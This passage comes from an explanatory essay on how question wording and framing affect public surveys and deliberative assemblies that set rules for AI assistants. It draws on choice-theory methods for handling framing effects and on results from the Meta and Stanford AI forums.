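| Evidential | Weigh both results alongside evidence on whether alerts help confused users. |
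| Partial preferences | Record the public as undecided on this rule, and ask which alternatives people reject in every wording. |
| Purification | Work out which wording misled people and follow the answer to the other. |
| Kelly | Let each side publish its own description of the rule, then ask people who have read both. |
| Disch | Propose a rule, seek out objections and revise it. |
| Kanwal and Tran | After adopting any rule, monitor how the assistant changes users' views of it. |

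Purification is the hardest of these to carry out, because the organiser can't tell which wording misled people. Recording the public as undecided is easier and more honest, and it leaves room for a new vote, more evidence or a round of objections. The danger is that a developer will treat "undecided" as "no" and have the assistant never contact anyone, which is also a rule the public hasn't approved.

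For some questions, the public may not need to choose a single rule. Frazier describes research suggesting that many disputes have no single correct set of values to vote on, and that AI systems could follow different values for different users. The public would set the limits, and each user could decide in advance, while well, whether the assistant may contact their family. The setting would still need a label, and more users would probably switch it on if the label used "alert" rather than "report". But they would be choosing only for themselves, and could change the setting later.

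## Asking the same question in several wordings

Most of these steps require the organiser to know how far people's answers depend on wording, and a survey with only one wording can't reveal that. Suppose a school is choosing rules for an AI homework assistant and puts two statements to parents:

- "The assistant should wait to give the answer until the student has tried the problem." 70% agree.
- "The assistant should refuse to give the answer until the student has tried the problem." 40% agree.

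Parents describe the same behaviour when they explain the two wordings of the rule in their own words, so the school treats the wordings as equivalent. But a majority supports the rule in one wording and opposes it in the other.

### What each design can detect

The simplest design assigns each parent one wording at random. It adds no questions, but it makes each result less precise. If 1,000 parents all read the same wording, the margin of error is about 3 points. If 500 read each of two wordings, it is just over 4 points for each result and about 6 for the gap between them. The school also learns only the net shift between the groups.

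The school can see whether individual parents switch answers only by asking the same parents twice, rewording some questions and repeating others unchanged as a baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the items in an annotation task, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a different session. They estimate that also testing for wording effects would add 15–25% to the cost of annotation.

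They also say that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15–20 repeated items. If 5–8% of items are repeats, that person would have to rate about 190 to 400 items. Paid annotators may do that many, but members of the public rarely will. Participants in the 2023 exercise by CIP and Anthropic voted on about 38 statements each, so 15 repeats would have lengthened the task by about 40%. In a public survey, a few repeats per person can show how often people switch answers at random overall, but not who is unreliable. People may also remember their first answer and stick to it, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students seem to have done.

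A third design gives some parents a statement and others its negation, which detects acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Acquiescence matters even to a researcher who only wants to compare groups. *What I Say Depends on How You Ask* (Bloem and Rahman, 2024) reports an experiment in which the framing of attitude statements changed the estimated relationship between people's attitudes and their other characteristics, and sometimes reversed its direction.

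Acquiescence could cause such a reversal. Suppose 50% of graduate parents favour the homework rule. Among non-graduate parents, 30% agree with any statement, and 40% of the rest favour the rule. Agreement among non-graduates is then 30% + 0.7 × 40% = 58%, so they seem keener on the rule than graduates. If the survey uses the negation instead, 72% of non-graduates agree with it, and only 28% seem to favour the rule. Bloem and Rahman suggest randomising the framing across respondents. In this example, that would give an average of 43% for non-graduates, correctly placing them below the graduates' 50%.

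None of these designs detects people who consistently understand a word differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could pass every consistency check while judging different qualities.

### Choices that depend on a frame

Economists have developed two closely related ways to describe answers like these. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, start from the standard model, in which a person's choice depends only on the set of available options, A. They add a frame, f, which is any observable feature of the situation that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of names on a ballot is one example. The person's choice is then written c(A, f). For a parent who switches:

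- c({accept, reject}, "wait") = accept
- c({accept, reject}, "refuse") = reject

If the school keeps the answers but not the wordings, it knows only that this parent sometimes accepts the rule and sometimes rejects it. Salant and Rubinstein show how much information this can lose with the example of a person who multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and picks the option with the highest result. With enough advertising any option can win, so without the advertisement counts, we can't infer anything about what the person values from a list of everything they have ever chosen.

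Suppose this person gives waiting a value of 3 and immediate answers a value of 2. With one advertisement for each, they choose waiting. With two for immediate answers and one for waiting, they choose immediate answers, by 4 (2 × 2) to 3. An observer who recorded the advertisements could infer that the person values waiting more, because they choose it when the advertising is equal. An organiser should likewise store the wording of the question with every answer.

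Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for evaluating options when a person's choices conflict. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, under any admissible frame. In symbols, x P* y means that

y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

Here X is the set of options, d is the frame, and C(X, d) contains the options the person would be willing to choose from X under that frame. A parent who accepts the homework rule under both wordings ranks accepting above rejecting, while a parent who switches ranks neither above the other.

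The rule requires no theory of what the parent truly wants, so it avoids the main difficulty with preference purification. It also cannot produce a circular ranking, provided the person would choose something from every set of options. Suppose a parent ranked waiting above hinting, hinting above answering at once, and answering at once above waiting. If the school offered all three, the parent could choose none of them, because another option would always rank higher. A survey that asks only about pairs can still produce a circular ranking, in which case the organiser should offer all three options together.

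Salant and Rubinstein discuss a similar ranking but are wary of treating it as a measure of well-being, partly because it can mix what people like with what they notice. Suppose a parent prefers hinting to waiting but always notices waiting first. When busy, the parent considers only waiting and picks it, but with more time the parent considers both and picks hinting. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then doesn't rank the two options, although the parent clearly prefers hinting.

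The rule also applies to one person at a time. For a group, Bernheim and Rangel count a change as an improvement only if every member ranks the new option higher. Almost no decision to adopt or reject a rule for an AI system would pass that test. Requiring a majority under every wording is a looser test, but it needs a separate argument for majority rule.

### Estimating what consistent choosers want

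Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the views of consistent choosers even when each person answers only once. They make four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change which option people actually prefer.
2. The frame people see is unrelated to how they would answer, as when chance decides who sees which.
3. People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
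4. The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

Consider a parent who agrees that the assistant should "refuse". By the fourth assumption, this parent would also have agreed that it should "wait", since nobody moves against the wording. So the 40% who agree with the unfavourable wording estimate the share of consistent supporters. Likewise, a parent who rejects "wait" would also have rejected "refuse", so 30% are consistent opponents. The answers of the other 30% depend on the wording. If *f* is support under the favourable wording and *u* is support under the unfavourable one, then:

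support among consistent choosers = *u* / (*u* + 1 − *f*) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 57%

With 500 parents per wording, the margin of error is about 4 points.

The same formula can correct for acquiescence if the two wordings are a statement and its negation. Among the non-graduates above, apparent support was 58% with the statement and 28% with the negation. The formula gives 28 / (28 + 42) = 40%, the true level of support among those who don't agree with everything.

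The formula doesn't remove guesses. Suppose 20% of parents guess and split evenly under either wording. Guesses then make up 10 points of the 40% who agree with "refuse" and 10 points of the 30% who disagree with "wait", so the formula counts them all as consistent. Without them, support would be 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%.

The fourth assumption is the most fragile. Some parents might like firmness and accept "refuse" but reject "wait". Both results would stay the same if more parents moved in each direction:

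| Moved against the wording | Moved with the wording | Consistent supporters | Consistent opponents | Support among consistent choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

When the formula gives more than 50%, as it does here, it understates the majority among consistent choosers if some parents move against the wording. But as more of them do, that majority represents fewer parents, down to only a tenth of them in the last row.

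The assumption matters more for estimates of what everyone prefers. If nobody moves against the wording, overall support must lie between 40% and 70%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people could in that case prefer one option even though a majority chose the other under every frame tested. An organiser can partly check the assumption by looking at subgroups. It is false if any subgroup agrees more with "refuse" than with "wait" by more than sampling error can explain.

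The third assumption can fail too. If both statements exaggerate how much waiting helps students learn, they might mislead some parents into accepting the rule whichever one they read. Goldin and Reck's method would not correct this error, because it removes only the effect of the difference between the two wordings.

### Four ways to decide

The school could use these results in at least four ways. Suppose it will adopt the rule if more than 50% support it.

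| Decision rule | Support | Outcome | How it treats the 30% who depend on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a majority under every wording | 40% at the lowest | Fails | Counts them all as opponents |
| Average the wordings | 55% | Passes | Counts half as supporters |
| Count only consistent choosers | 57% | Passes | Leaves them out |
| Report the range | 40–70% | Stays open | Doesn't assign them to a side |

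The last column assumes that nobody moves against the wording. Consistent supporters make up 40% of parents, so the rule has majority support only if more than a third of the other 30% would favour it on reflection. The survey provides no direct evidence of how many would.

Researchers often average across wordings when they test AI models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes asking models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values, in 6 to 20 paraphrases each and combining the answers into one distribution. The models' answers sometimes changed with the spelling of "organisation" or a capital letter in "God". Averaging seems reasonable for differences like these, because nobody would defend one spelling as a better way to ask. It is harder to justify when each wording reminds people of a different reason, because the average then depends on how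 often the organiser uses each wording. If four parents in five read "refuse", for example, average support falls to 46% and the rule fails.

Even with an equal split, averaging pulls the result towards 50%, because people whose answers follow the wording add equally to both sides. Goldin and Reck (2016), in *Framing Effects in Survey Research*, therefore advise against the usual practice of randomising the wording and pooling the answers. They add that when wording moves people in different directions, the estimate for consistent choosers is also biased, but less than the pooled average.

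If the split is equal, this bias can't change the outcome of a simple majority vote, because the average and the estimate for consistent choosers are both above 50% exactly when *u* is greater than 1 − *f*. It can change the outcome when a rule requires more than a simple majority. Suppose 95% support a statement under one wording and 75% under another, in each of two opinion groups. The average in each group is 85%, which just misses the cut-off for the 2023 constitution. Support among consistent choosers is 75 / (75 + 5) ≈ 94%, which passes.

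Requiring a majority under every wording prevents a rule from passing only because the question used a favourable verb. But a rule that fails this test has not necessarily been rejected. Opposition to the homework rule is 30% under one wording and 60% under the other, so a proposal to reject the rule would also fail. Keeping the assistant's current behaviour by default may be sensible if a bad new rule would do more harm than a delay, but the school should choose the default before it sees the results.

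If the decision can wait, reporting the range is the best of the four options. The range shows that 40% of parents support the rule under its least popular wording and 30% oppose it under its most popular one, without counting the rest as votes they might not stand by. If the school has to decide now, the estimate for consistent choosers is more useful than the average because it doesn't depend on how many parents read each wording, though it still depends on which wordings the school tested.

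### Choosing the set of wordings

An organiser who tests several wordings still has to choose them, and could choose them to get a particular result. Suppose the school adds a third statement. It could write that the assistant should "deny" students the answer until they have tried, which 25% support, or that it should "give students a chance to try first", which 85% support. As before, suppose everyone who supports the first version also supports the second.

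| Wordings tested | Lowest support | Average | Consistent choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" and "refuse" | 40% | 55% | 57% |
| With "deny" added | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| With "give a chance" added | 40% | 65% | 73% |

One hostile wording turns a majority of consistent choosers into a minority, and one friendly wording gives the rule nearly three quarters of them.

Adding wordings also makes it harder for a rule to win a majority under all of them. Suppose support for a rule averages 60% but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the rule has an 89% chance of winning a majority under a randomly chosen wording. Its chance of winning a majority under every wording is 80% with two wordings, 33% with ten and 5% with 26. Similarly, under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, enlarging the set of admissible situations can only remove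 rankings.

They reject following whichever answer people give under most frames. Anyone can invent more variations of a frame, so counting them shows little, and an unusual frame may make the options clearest. They would instead exclude a choice if there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, a choice that isn't taken as evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

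For the homework rule, the school could exclude the word "deny" if parents who read it think the assistant will never give the answer. It should not exclude the word merely because it lowers support. If people disagree about whether a wording is misleading, the school would follow Bernheim and Rangel's approach by reporting the results with and without it.

The school could also ask parents which wording is fairest. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that a choice between choices can settle the matter, because it is one more choice made under its own frame, and someone would have to justify giving it priority. This objection doesn't apply to letting supporters and opponents agree on a wording, which relies on fairness rather than on finding parents' true preferences.

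Another safeguard is to write a large pool of wordings before the survey and choose among them at random. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) does this with simulated agents instead of people. It uses 26 registered wordings for each rule given to the agents, and draws random subsets to estimate how much the result depends on the number of wordings. For one rule, half the wordings raised the outcome and half lowered it, so a researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either direction. The effects ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations.

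Choosing wordings at random from a pool stops the organiser from picking favourites within it, but someone still has to write the pool. If supporters and opponents each contribute half and both can see the full list, neither side can leave out the wordings that hurt its case without the other noticing. The objection therefore has some force against any survey, but it is strongest against a survey with one wording, because the organiser has chosen the only wording respondents see.

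### Who counts as inconsistent

Counting only consistent choosers may also exclude people who have had less time to think about AI or less experience using it. Goldin and Reck's own data suggest this concern is serious. They studied a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% did. Afterward, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. The frame here is the default rather than the wording, but the calculation is the same. About 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

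The consistent choosers differed from other employees. After adjusting for age, race and sex, Goldin and Reck estimate that employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. They may have had a good reason, since employees had to stay for two years to keep the employer's contributions and many expected to leave sooner. A firm that looked only at consistent choosers would have given too little weight to the interests of employees like these.

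The same could happen with the homework rule. Suppose half the parents use AI often and half rarely do:

| Parents | Support "wait" | Support "refuse" | Consistent choosers | Support among consistent choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI often | 80% | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| Rarely use AI | 60% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 70% | 57% |

The rule has a majority among consistent choosers overall only because frequent users make up nearly two thirds of them. Goldin and Reck correct for this by calculating support separately for each group and weighting the groups by their share of the population. With equal weights, support is (78% + 20%) / 2 = 49%, and the rule narrowly fails.

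This assumes that people whose answers depend on the wording would divide like the consistent choosers in their group. In the pension data, weighting by pay, age, sex and race lowered estimated support for enrolling from 77.7% to 75.0%. A different model, which assumes that people follow the default when they have little to gain from choosing, lowered it to 69.2%. Parents who switch because they see good reasons on both sides may be more evenly divided than other parents in their group, so the school should try more than one assumption.

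It is unclear whether inconsistency varies as much between groups in surveys about AI. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of such variation among annotators, but their measure of inconsistency may be only weakly related to sensitivity to wording. An organiser can check for group differences without labelling any individual as inconsistent, by comparing how much each group's answers change with the wording, but a developer who filters annotators has to label individuals and discard their answers.

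An organiser could make the question easier to answer instead of discounting people who switch. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for a company that wants to use its customers' data. 65% of customers allow it when they have to opt out and 40% when they have to opt in, so 75% are consistent, and 53% of those are willing to share. The company then makes its privacy controls simpler for a random group of customers. In that group, the figures become 50% and 45%, so 95% are consistent.

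The simpler controls made another 20% of customers consistent, but only a quarter of them are willing to share. Including them lowers support among consistent choosers from 53% to 47%, so the original majority depended on leaving out people who found the controls too hard to use.

A school could likewise give a random half of the parents a worked example of the assistant's behaviour or more time to read the question. Goldin and Reck's method requires that this help make parents less sensitive to the wording without changing what they prefer. Extra time probably meets that condition. A talk on how children learn might not, because it could persuade parents as well as inform them.

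## Deliberation in assemblies and forums

Organisers of assemblies give people briefing papers, experts to question and other members of the public to argue with. They hope that opinions formed this way will depend less on how the question is worded.

Discussion could have that effect for several reasons. Someone may restate the proposal in words that others weren't given. Other people will mention considerations that the question did not bring to mind. Having to give reasons may also help, since it is hard to explain to a neighbour why an assistant should "alert" a family but not "report" to it. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys changed their opinions while explaining them.

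Voting on statements provides much less of this. Participants in the Polis exercise behind the 2023 constitution could read other people's statements, but couldn't ask the writers what they meant or tell them why they were wrong. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, reserve the word "deliberation" for exchanges in which people respond to each other's arguments and weigh them even-handedly. By that standard, a large vote without replies isn't deliberation.

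The effect of discussion should depend on whether participants have read the same wording. The town resident in the earlier example has ten evenly balanced considerations, recalls three, and agrees to Sunday opening 65% of the time under the "serve readers" wording and 35% under "librarians work". If three residents who read the same wording pool what they recall, each judges by nine considerations recalled with the same tilt. Agreement becomes 73% under "serve readers" and 27% under "librarians work", widening the gap from 30 points to 46. If two residents have read each wording and all four pool their considerations, the tilts cancel and agreement is 50% whichever wording a resident read.

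### Druckman's experiment

James Druckman tested much the same idea in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Several hundred participants considered problems like the disease problem, with the same outcomes worded as gains or as losses, under one of four conditions:

- **Control.** Participants read one wording and answered.
- **Counter-framing.** Participants read one wording, then the same problem in the opposite wording, and answered.
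- **Uniform group.** Participants read one wording and discussed the problem with people who had read the same one.
- **Mixed group.** Participants discussed the problem in a group in which half had read each wording.

The usual framing effect appeared in the control condition. Counter-framing and mixed groups greatly reduced it, and in some comparisons removed it. Uniform groups reduced it much less.

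Participants in the counter-framing condition talked to nobody, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing the other wording rather than from conversation. *Deliberation and Framing* similarly argues that citizens can get many of the advantages of deliberation by reasoning over the competing frames that political parties offer. A survey organiser could copy the counter-framing condition for almost nothing by printing both wordings.

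A smaller gap doesn't show that people answered well, though, because participants who noticed that the two wordings described one problem may have chosen a compromise to look consistent. The discussions were also short and the problems invented, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how much a weekend-long assembly would achieve.

A related experiment by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), used newspaper-style articles on campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Conversations among people with conflicting perspectives eliminated the articles' effect, but conversations among people who shared a perspective did not. The experiment doesn't test description invariance, because the articles gave different arguments, but its results support the same conclusion.

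In *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (2009), Milch, Weber and colleagues gave a risky choice to individuals and to existing groups who had to decide together. The wording affected the groups about as much as the individuals. Each group saw only one version of the problem, so the result fits Druckman's finding that groups whose members all saw the same wording offer little protection against its effects.

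That is a problem for real assemblies, because organisers normally give every member the same question and briefing. Members may disagree strongly, and the briefing may list arguments on both sides, which makes an assembly more like the counter-framing condition. But each table is still a uniform group in the sense that its members have all seen the same wording of the question.

### Orderly rankings are not stable ones

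Deliberation seems to change the structure of people's preferences. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a method Fishkin developed, a representative sample answers a survey, reads a briefing, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again.

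The researchers looked at whether rankings were **single-peaked**. Rankings have this property if the options can be placed in a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, in either direction. Take three settings for an assistant's memory: it remembers nothing, it asks first, or it remembers everything. Three equal groups rank them as follows:

1. nothing, asks, everything
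2. asks, everything, nothing
3. everything, nothing, asks

Two of the three groups prefer "nothing" to "asks", two prefer "asks" to "everything", and two prefer "everything" to "nothing", so the majority preferences form a cycle. The cycle arises because the third group ranks the middle option, "asks", last. If discussion leads its members to rank "asks" second, all three rankings become single-peaked and "asks" beats both alternatives.

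List and colleagues found that rankings moved closer to single-peakedness after deliberation, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. That helps an organiser who needs a majority winner, but it doesn't show whether another wording would have produced a different one. Even if every ranking in two assemblies were perfectly single-peaked, one assembly might discuss what the assistant "remembers" and mostly favour "everything", while the other discusses what it "keeps on file" and mostly favours "nothing".

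### Who writes the question

Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argue for citizens' panels as a remedy in a 2014 chapter, *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects*. They worry more about dominant descriptions of an issue than about pairs of equivalent sentences, because a dominant description can keep people from considering alternatives at all. A panel can counteract this if its organisers recruit people with different outlooks, present competing descriptions and have facilitators draw out views the group has ignored.

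An obvious objection is that organisers still choose the question, the briefing papers and the experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how much was decided for participants at the forum on chatbots that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023. Meta selected the four countries, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Participants wrote questions for the experts, but they voted on 38 proposals that the organisers had prepared, each with its own list of pros and cons.

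One proposal was that chatbots should draw on people's earlier conversations "to offer the best user experience", even without telling them. The quoted phrase is an argument for the proposal. An organiser less favourable to the idea could have proposed that chatbots "reuse people's past conversations without telling them". Committees that check a briefing for balance will notice a missing argument more easily than a favourable phrase inside the proposal.

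This objection applies more strongly to company forums. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says that the forum gathers feedback on questions the industry is considering. These may not be the questions the public most wants to answer. The objection doesn't defeat Calvert and Warren's proposal, because the design can include competing descriptions. An organiser who adopts the proposal should let people with opposing views write the question too.

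### Which AI assemblies involved discussion

The first alignment assemblies mostly collected votes. CIP's 2023 exercise with OpenAI used a wikisurvey, in which people vote on ideas and can add their own, and the one with Anthropic used Polis. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, calls its 2023 work on AI "online deliberations", but also reports the results as agreement with statements. In a global agenda-setting exercise, 307 of the 389 statements got at least 70% agreement. In a track where young people discussed regional and cultural variation, only 2 of 51 did. The statements differed, as did the topics and participants, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

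In Stanford's forums, people talk in small groups by video. An automated moderator manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who haven't spoken.

| Forum | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 in four countries |
| Meta, October 2024 | AI agents | About 900 in five countries |
| US national deliberation, October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 202 nationally and 52 in Colorado |
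| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | AI agents | 503 in the US and India |

None of the published accounts of these forums mentions giving different participants different wordings of the same proposal.

### What changed in Meta's 2023 forum

Some opinions changed considerably. Before the discussions, 44% of American participants favoured using past conversations without informing the user and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% were in favour and 52% were against. American participants also changed their minds about how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot. Support for "every time" it responds, initially the most popular answer, fell from 34% to 19%, and telling users when they first register became the most popular, with 39%.

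Part of such a change may come from answering the survey twice, so the forum had a control group of 1,108 people who took both surveys without deliberating. The table shows the change in average support, on a scale from 0 to 10, for using past conversations without informing the user. The change among controls is the first column minus the last.

| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference |
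|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, people who never joined a discussion changed about half as much as those who did, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. If a forum had published only its participants' first and last surveys, the whole change would have appeared to result from discussion.

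Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls in this way for 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Thirty of the 144 differences were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change opinions. However, this evidence is weaker than a clean experiment would provide, because people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who don't. Only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls answered the second survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began.

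The participants moved against a proposal that contained a flattering phrase, which suggests that they weren't simply following the phrase. But they might have been more opposed if the organisers had left it out, so their change of opinion doesn't show whether the wording influenced them.

### Clues about consistency

The forum's proposals allow a rough check on whether discussion made people more consistent. One proposal was that chatbots should use data such as the user's online activity to personalise conversations, and another added "with the permission of the user". The two proposals differ in substance, so people ought to answer them differently, and discussion should make the difference clearer.

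| Country | Extra support with permission, before | Extra support with permission, after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 14 points | 18 points |
| Germany | 26 points | 26 points |
| Spain | 15 points | 21 points |
| United States | 21 points | 27 points |

The gap grew in three countries and barely changed in Germany. An organiser would want to see this if the difference were real, but a gap between equivalent wordings should shrink.

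A third proposal was that chatbots should prioritise standardised responses that don't rely on user data or online activity. This conflicts with the first proposal, yet after the discussions 65% of Brazilian participants favoured using online activity and 61% favoured standardised responses. The same people answered both questions, so at least 26% favoured both. Before the discussions, that minimum was 21%.

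Someone could consistently hold both views, for instance by wanting standard answers in general and personal ones where they help. Acquiescence could also explain the agreement with both. A weekend of argument about trade-offs did not lower this minimum. The organisers could find the people who agreed with both proposals and ask them which should take priority when the two conflict.

### Does reshuffling mean reconsidering?

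In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyse the Stanford forums to see whether deliberation changes how participants rank relative to one another in their support for a proposal. A pair of participants keeps its order if the one who was more supportive before the forum is still more supportive afterwards. The researchers use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, with a rule for handling ties.

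On a typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.385 among controls and 0.327 among participants who deliberated. Each pair either keeps or reverses its order, so the share that keeps it is (1 + τ)/2, or 69% for controls and 66% for participants. The difference is small but consistent, with τ lower among participants on 41 of 44 questions. Meta's earlier forum on virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, produced a similar result.

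Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects reconsideration. It may, but people who answered at random would reshuffle even more, and their τ would be close to zero. A lower τ could therefore mean either that people thought again or that their answers became less steady. Even among controls, who merely answered the same questions twice, nearly a third of pairs switched order.

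Deliberation didn't reliably make people's opinions converge either. Opinions became more spread out on 39% of questions in the earlier forum and 9% in the 2023 one, compared with 2–3% among controls.

The researchers also examined what people said in a 2021 forum on political and economic reform, with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. A language model rated 6,232 statements from 0 to 2 for how strongly they supported the proposal under discussion. When one group's statements averaged half a point higher than another's, its opinion of the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. People who said nothing about a proposal moved in the same direction, by about three quarters as much. Supportive statements were associated with larger shifts when speakers backed them with examples or anecdotes, but new points had no detectable extra influence.

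These are correlations, and some speakers may have been voicing opinions they had already formed from the briefing. But if what people hear in the room sways them, a proposal's wording could also affect them indirectly, by influencing what the first speakers say. Their examples could then influence everyone else, including people whom the wording itself barely affected.

### The forums of 2024 and 2025

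Meta's third forum, in October 2024, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers and were uncomfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they couldn't see. Agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI fell during this forum, although agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in all four countries the year before. The countries, technology and wording all differed between the two forums, so any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

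*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberation on Colorado's law with 52 participants from Colorado and a control group of 67. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference between them is about 18 points. A wording effect the size of the one in DeKay's complete descriptions would be too small to detect.

Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the November 2025 forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that people supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had to get the user's final approval. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside groups including CIP and the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted the briefing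 materials, and another forum with more companies was due in 2026.

The finding about approval is probably less sensitive to wording than a finding about one sentence, because it compares people's views of two kinds of agent. A new wording would have to affect those views differently to overturn the finding that people distinguish between the two. A company that wants to know what share of people would accept an agent in medicine, with or without approval, has less reliable evidence.

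### Proposals for a global assembly

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed an assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), they argue that companies and governments are in a "stag hunt", where each would prefer a shared slowdown to racing ahead, but only if it trusts the others to slow down too. That trust requires someone to verify what the companies are doing, and a witness all sides find credible. Evaluators the companies have engaged can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of companies and governments, with members who reflect humanity's diversity, could help.

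An assembly's credibility would depend partly on the question it was asked. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. The share of American adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Wording may explain only some of that 22-point gap, because the pollsters and dates also differed, and "moving too fast" is a different claim from "should slow down". Every poll found a majority, which is reassuring, but a government that disliked an assembly's verdict could easily blame the question.

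Other proposals would connect many assemblies. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend international public deliberation linked to local community assemblies. They published the white paper in July to coincide with the opening of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) calls this link a "docking point". The campaign behind the proposal, Citizens' Track on AI, held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

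A toolkit would spread good practice, but it could also lead many communities to use the same wording. If a hundred communities discuss the same sentence and reach the same conclusion, their agreement will look like a hundred independent pieces of evidence, even though any bias in the wording would affect them all.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether deliberation keeps the wording of a question from affecting an assembly's conclusions, researchers would have to randomly assign whole assemblies to different wordings and compare what they conclude. In a near precedent, Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) compared groups of students to see how experience with deliberative ways of framing issues affected the discussion they later promoted. In another, Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* discusses how two types of issue framing affect group dialogue and problem-solving. Both concern broader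 ways of presenting an issue, not equivalent wordings of one proposal.

The experiment also needs two wordings at the end. Consider the statements "AI companies should test new models for longer before releasing them" and "AI companies should delay releasing new models so that they can test them for longer". Half the assemblies discuss the first and half the second. In the final survey, chance decides which statement each member answers, whatever their assembly discussed. The results might look like this invented example:

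| | Agree with "test for longer" | Agree with "delay" |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 70% | 50% |
| After discussing "test for longer" | 68% | 66% |
| After discussing "delay" | 52% | 50% |

Within each assembly, the gap between the wordings has shrunk from 20 points to 2, but the two sets of assemblies still differ by 16 points. The members have become consistent by settling on the view that their own assembly's wording encouraged, much as LeBoeuf and Shafir's students repeated the answer they had given first. An organiser who ran only one assembly and tested both wordings at the end would see only the 2-point gap and would wrongly conclude that deliberation had removed the effect of the wording.

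One assembly per wording would not be enough, because assemblies also differ for other reasons, such as a persuasive member or a memorable expert. If support varied between assemblies with a standard deviation of 10 points even under the same wording, a comparison of two assemblies would have a margin of error of about 28 points. With ten assemblies per wording, the margin would be about 9 points. Twenty assemblies of 50 people would need 1,000 participants, fewer than Meta's 2023 forum had.

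Researchers could save money by randomly assigning the wordings to small groups within a single forum, but all the groups attend the same expert sessions, where they would hear the other wording. Automated moderation may make separate assemblies affordable. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether online groups with an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the same effects as face-to-face deliberative polls.

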